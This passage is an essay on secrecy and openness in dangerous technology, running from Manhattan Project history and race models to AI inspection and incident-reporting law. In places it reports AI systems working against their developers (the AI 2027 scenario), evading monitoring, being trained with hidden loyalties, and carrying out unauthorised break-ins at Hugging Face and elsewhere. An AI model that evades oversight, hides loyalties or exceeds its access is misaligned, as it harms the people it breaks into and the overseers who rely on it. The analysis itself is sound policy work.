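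By March the Columbia physicists had detected the neutrons, and Szilard's circle proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to the scheme, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

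Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and the French found it hard to believe everyone would keep a pact they had heard about only from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate press report had convinced them that the news was already out in America. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons. Weart says the article prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting research.

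Szilard had more success after war broke out. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the department, took Szilard's side.

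Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee of scientists that screened fission papers for American journals. No government official took part.

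### Did the missing figure mislead Germany?

In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a sample of Siemens graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German researchers turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his own figure for carbon, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed", because the Germans would have had reason to doubt Bothe's.

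Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to think publication would have made little difference. Bothe's measurement was fairly accurate for the graphite he had, which contained boron, a very strong neutron absorber. Park et al. recalculated the impurities in the wartime samples and found the equivalent of 6.6 parts of boron per million in the German graphite, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples.

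Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The army therefore already had the main clue it could have gotten from Fermi's figure. Germany lacked petroleum coke, the raw material for the purest graphite. Imports from America had stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke that Germany made from coal.

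The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after they found an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and officials gave graphite the highest priority in war production. The figure that Szilard worked to keep secret was also unreliable. Fermi's result was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly by mistake. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave a number more than 60% higher.

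Turner's paper on plutonium may have been a more valuable secret, although the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a similar route to a bomb in July 1940. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of the researcher Katja Grace's study of Szilard, his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems fair. Withholding the figure was a reasonable precaution even if it achieved little, because Szilard could not have known in 1940 that Germany would run short of coke.

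The precaution also had drawbacks. The missing papers helped Flyorov work out that the Allies were building a bomb, and the secrecy lasted much longer than the emergency. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian described how Szilard's system changed gradually between 1939 and 1943, from individual self-censorship to screening by journals and civilian officials, and then to military secrecy. Even the military planners had expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

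### Protecting a careful leader

Secrecy can also be useful when everyone will get the technology eventually. Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead and needs six months to test a new system properly. It can finish the tests and still be first. If theft cuts the lead to two months, the developer has to choose between skipping most of the tests and letting a less careful rival overtake it.

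*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a case. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model. That autumn, the company's researchers find signs that a newer model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. The main argument for carrying on is that China is only a couple of months behind. In one ending, the committee decides to carry on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system.

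The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that events would go this way. It shows how a theft could limit a company's choices months later, when the company discovers a danger nobody knew about at the time of the theft. But the argument works only if the leading company would spend the extra time on safety. A company that used its lead to make a more powerful model or capture a market would leave the public no safer.

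### Mistakes that stay inside

In a dispute on the Extropians' list about suppressing technology, Yudkowsky objected that a secret AI project escapes public supervision and error correction. Den Otter wanted to curb AI, and Yudkowsky warned in September 1999 that this could drive it underground. Den Otter thought that frightening the public would more likely make projects tighten their security, which would "buy us some time". When Yudkowsky asked who would gain the time, den Otter said all of mankind would.

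Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed on stopping dangerous technology from spreading once it existed. Yudkowsky thought suppressing research and development only did more damage. Den Otter replied that AI and nanotechnology would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so the best way to stop them spreading was to delay their invention.

Den Otter was right that security can give a project more time, since it slows both the project and anyone hoping to copy it. But people have to use that time to find and fix the dangers, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to do so. The Manhattan Project had this problem at Oak Ridge, where workers were purifying uranium. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that a visiting colleague found them storing large amounts of it dissolved in water. Most of the staff knew nothing about chain reactions. Army officers knew roughly how much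 uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were harmless. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction.

Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger, but he first needed the army's permission to tell the staff what they were handling. The army gave way when he said, as Robert Oppenheimer had instructed him, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Secrecy had created the danger, and the plant avoided an accident because one visitor knew enough to recognise it.

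Secrecy can also prevent other people from learning from an accident. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet Union's main plutonium plant, after its cooling system failed. Over the next two years officials moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area without publicly explaining why. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had known of an accident for years but had kept quiet. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion only in 1989.

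AI developers could repeat either mistake. A company that compartmentalises its work might give engineers a model without telling them that another team has seen it evade monitoring. If the model then caused damage inside the company and the company kept the incident secret, competitors training similar models would not know to look for the same behaviour.

### Fear of a hidden rival

People who can't see what a rival is doing often assume the worst. American and British scientists began work on the bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942, when the Manhattan Project was just beginning, the German army handed its uranium research to a civilian ministry, having decided that the work would not affect the war soon enough. Allied investigators did not find convincing evidence of how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, and by then the project was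 too far advanced for most of those involved to consider stopping.

The same thing happened with missiles. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, satellite photographs helped them reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged the United States to build far more missiles than it needed to keep up.

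Vannevar Bush, who had pushed the American bomb project into production, warned President Truman in a September 1945 letter that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world." Wellerstein quoted the letter to Grace. Bush wanted international control. He also argued that the United States could not keep its science from Russia without keeping it from most American scientists, and that Russian spies would probably still obtain a good deal of it.

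Secret research may also give whoever controls it power over everyone else. In 1999 Yudkowsky said that if Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he would want the company to conquer the world at once so that nobody else could get the technology. He thought the United States should have done the same with the atomic bomb. Den Otter thought an American attempt would probably have ended in nuclear holocaust. Even if it had succeeded, he wrote, he would not have trusted the United States with absolute power, because it would probably have become a very nasty dictatorship.

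In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a more detailed version of den Otter's argument. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead. The leaders of a secret project might also train its models to be loyal to them personally while appearing to follow the law. An outside auditor might discover this, but few employees could if only a handful of people were allowed to examine the training.

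### When knowing more makes a race worse

The missile forecasts suggest that rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of competition to build AI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that knowing more can instead make rivals less safe.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

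The teams also care who wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team is equally happy for a rival to succeed if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In this example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and capabilities can range from 0 to 2. The leader happens to have a capability of 1.2 and the other team 0.8. The table shows the outcome when each team chooses its best response to the other.

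| What the teams know | Leader's choice of safety | Risk in this example | Average risk, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Average risk, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 0.6 | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% | 67% |

When the teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind realises that it can win only by taking fewer precautions. If it takes none, its score is 0.8, so the leader must keep its own score from falling below 0.8. This limits the leader's safety level to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without falling behind is its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1.

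When they know nothing, neither team can tell whether cutting a precaution would change the result, but each knows that it would make its own AI more dangerous. With *n* teams, the best choice for each is:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, this gives full safety. With four teams, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%. Reducing enmity also helps, because a team that doesn't mind losing has less reason to cut precautions.

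However, more information can sometimes reduce the risk. If capabilities run from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability, but 42% when both teams know both capabilities, because some leading teams can then see that they are far enough ahead to take every precaution.

The model also leaves out the main danger in the missile case, where American forecasters badly overestimated Soviet capabilities. The model's uninformed teams at least know the true range of possible capabilities. A team that wrongly believes it is far behind may cut precautions for no reason. The teams in the model also cannot use what they know to negotiate. Governments need information about each other's projects before they can agree to limits or deter each other by threatening sabotage.

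*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a more complex model and finds that a close race can sometimes be safer than an uneven one. A team that is far behind may think it can win only by being reckless, while a team that is nearly level can hope to win without taking such risks. If so, stealing from the leader could occasionally reduce the danger by narrowing the gap. But theft also makes rivals more hostile, which increases the risk in both models.

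### Deciding what to publish

In the race model, teams either have information or lack it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes between openness about an AI developer's source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people can use the technology and improve it. In the longer run, sharing code and science could leave several developers almost level just as AI becomes very powerful. A developer that used a safety method that delayed its system or made it less capable would then lose to one that didn't. He thinks openness about capabilities might have the same effect. But sharing code makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits, so people who worry mainly about concentrated power may still prefer it.

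Openness about safety techniques and goals looks better on both counts. If a leading company publishes a way to detect deception in its models, a rival can make its models safer without getting closer to the lead. Publishing goals also gives outsiders a standard to judge a developer by.

It is hard to publish safety work without also helping developers build more capable AI. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It also helped turn language models into popular products and intensified competition between companies. On the other hand, a company can describe almost any embarrassing result as too dangerous to publish, and outsiders who haven't seen it can't easily object.

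### Open brain emulation

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that openness would make brain emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run the emulations, but that it may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable".

Their reasoning starts from the fact that anyone with an emulation and enough processors can run many copies of it. If owners can protect their processors, open research would spread the technology widely and let many people check the software, so no single group would suddenly gain an enormous workforce. If attackers can easily take over other people's computers, they could run many copies on the stolen machines, and published software would save them from having to develop their own. The copies might also be unwilling, since stealing an emulation amounts to kidnapping a person.

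Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to expect that computers could be made secure, so they tentatively recommended open research and open-source software. Later evidence is less encouraging, at least for attacks by states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect AI weights from the most capable governments, and an uploading project would have to protect its files from the same attackers. Security might improve before anyone can upload a human, and the recommendation depends on how secure computers are by then.

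Some AI safety researchers now object to brain-emulation research for a different reason. Before a project could emulate a whole human mind, it would produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one kind of brain cell learns or a simulated piece of mouse cortex. AI developers could copy such a component, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes, with no guarantee that the result would share human values. The research would then add to the dangers of AI long before it produced an upload that might help to manage them.

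Engineers might make this more likely by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. Training a system to perform well is much easier than training it to work as a person's brain does, so the trained parts could make the emulation more capable but less human.

An isolated project that released nothing until it had a complete upload would struggle to stay secret, because it would have to employ many specialists for years, and people who left would take its methods with them. It would also be cut off from most of the neuroscientists who could help. Critics who make this argument therefore tend to oppose the research altogether.

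The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that trying to build complete emulations is risky, but he supports mapping the brain's wiring. Neuroscientists have already studied small pieces of the cortex in great detail, so he thinks a full map would add little that AI developers could use. It could reveal much more about the older parts of the brain that produce drives such as compassion, which might help people design AI with good motives. Nobody can yet test who is right, because researchers have not produced a partial emulation that is useful for AI.

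### Letting some outsiders in

A project can keep its designs from the public and still show them to a few inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for this. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer displays and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. These rules should give inspectors a better chance of detecting cheating than the visitors to Dimona had. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules work in a real dispute.

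Physicists have also designed inspections that reveal almost nothing about the weapons inspected. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston suggested a way to confirm that two nuclear warheads have the same design without showing it to the inspector. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into detectors that count them. The warhead's owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring the total to an agreed number.

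Suppose that number is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at a certain point. The owner preloads the detector at that point with a count of 700. A genuine warhead brings the count to 1,000 there and at every other point, so the inspector sees only a uniform pattern. A fake that lets 450 through brings it to 1,150. To stop the owner from preparing special detectors for a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead.

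This method needs one warhead that everyone accepts as real. AI has no equivalent, because there is no model that everyone accepts as safe and that others could be compared with. Inspectors of an AI project would have to examine the training, test the model and question the staff, and would learn some valuable secrets in the process. The project would have to vet the inspectors as carefully as its own employees, since any of them could be a spy.

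Another weakness of cleared overseers is that they often depend on the organisation they are supposed to check. A secret court has supervised much of the NSA's surveillance since 1978. In 2013 its chief judge, Reggie Walton, told the Washington Post that the court had to rely on the government's own reports of its mistakes and could not investigate them independently.

AI evaluators have run into similar problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training that outside testers seldom get to ask. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. But a company that can veto a report could remove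 the findings the public most needs.

Embedding evaluators inside a company could make them less dependent on what it chooses to show them. They would work there for months, with access to internal records and the right to report serious dangers to a regulator without the company's permission. Events in 2026 suggest this access would be useful. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents only after the victim announced it, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by reviewing old test records. An outsider without access to the developers' records would have had little chance of tracing either case.

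California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and may not punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Incident reports stay confidential, but the office will publish anonymised summaries of them from 2027.

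This gives officials some information without giving it to thieves, but the law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The same condition applies to stolen weights, so if a developer discovered that a foreign state had copied its best model, that part of the law would not require it to tell anyone unless someone had been hurt.
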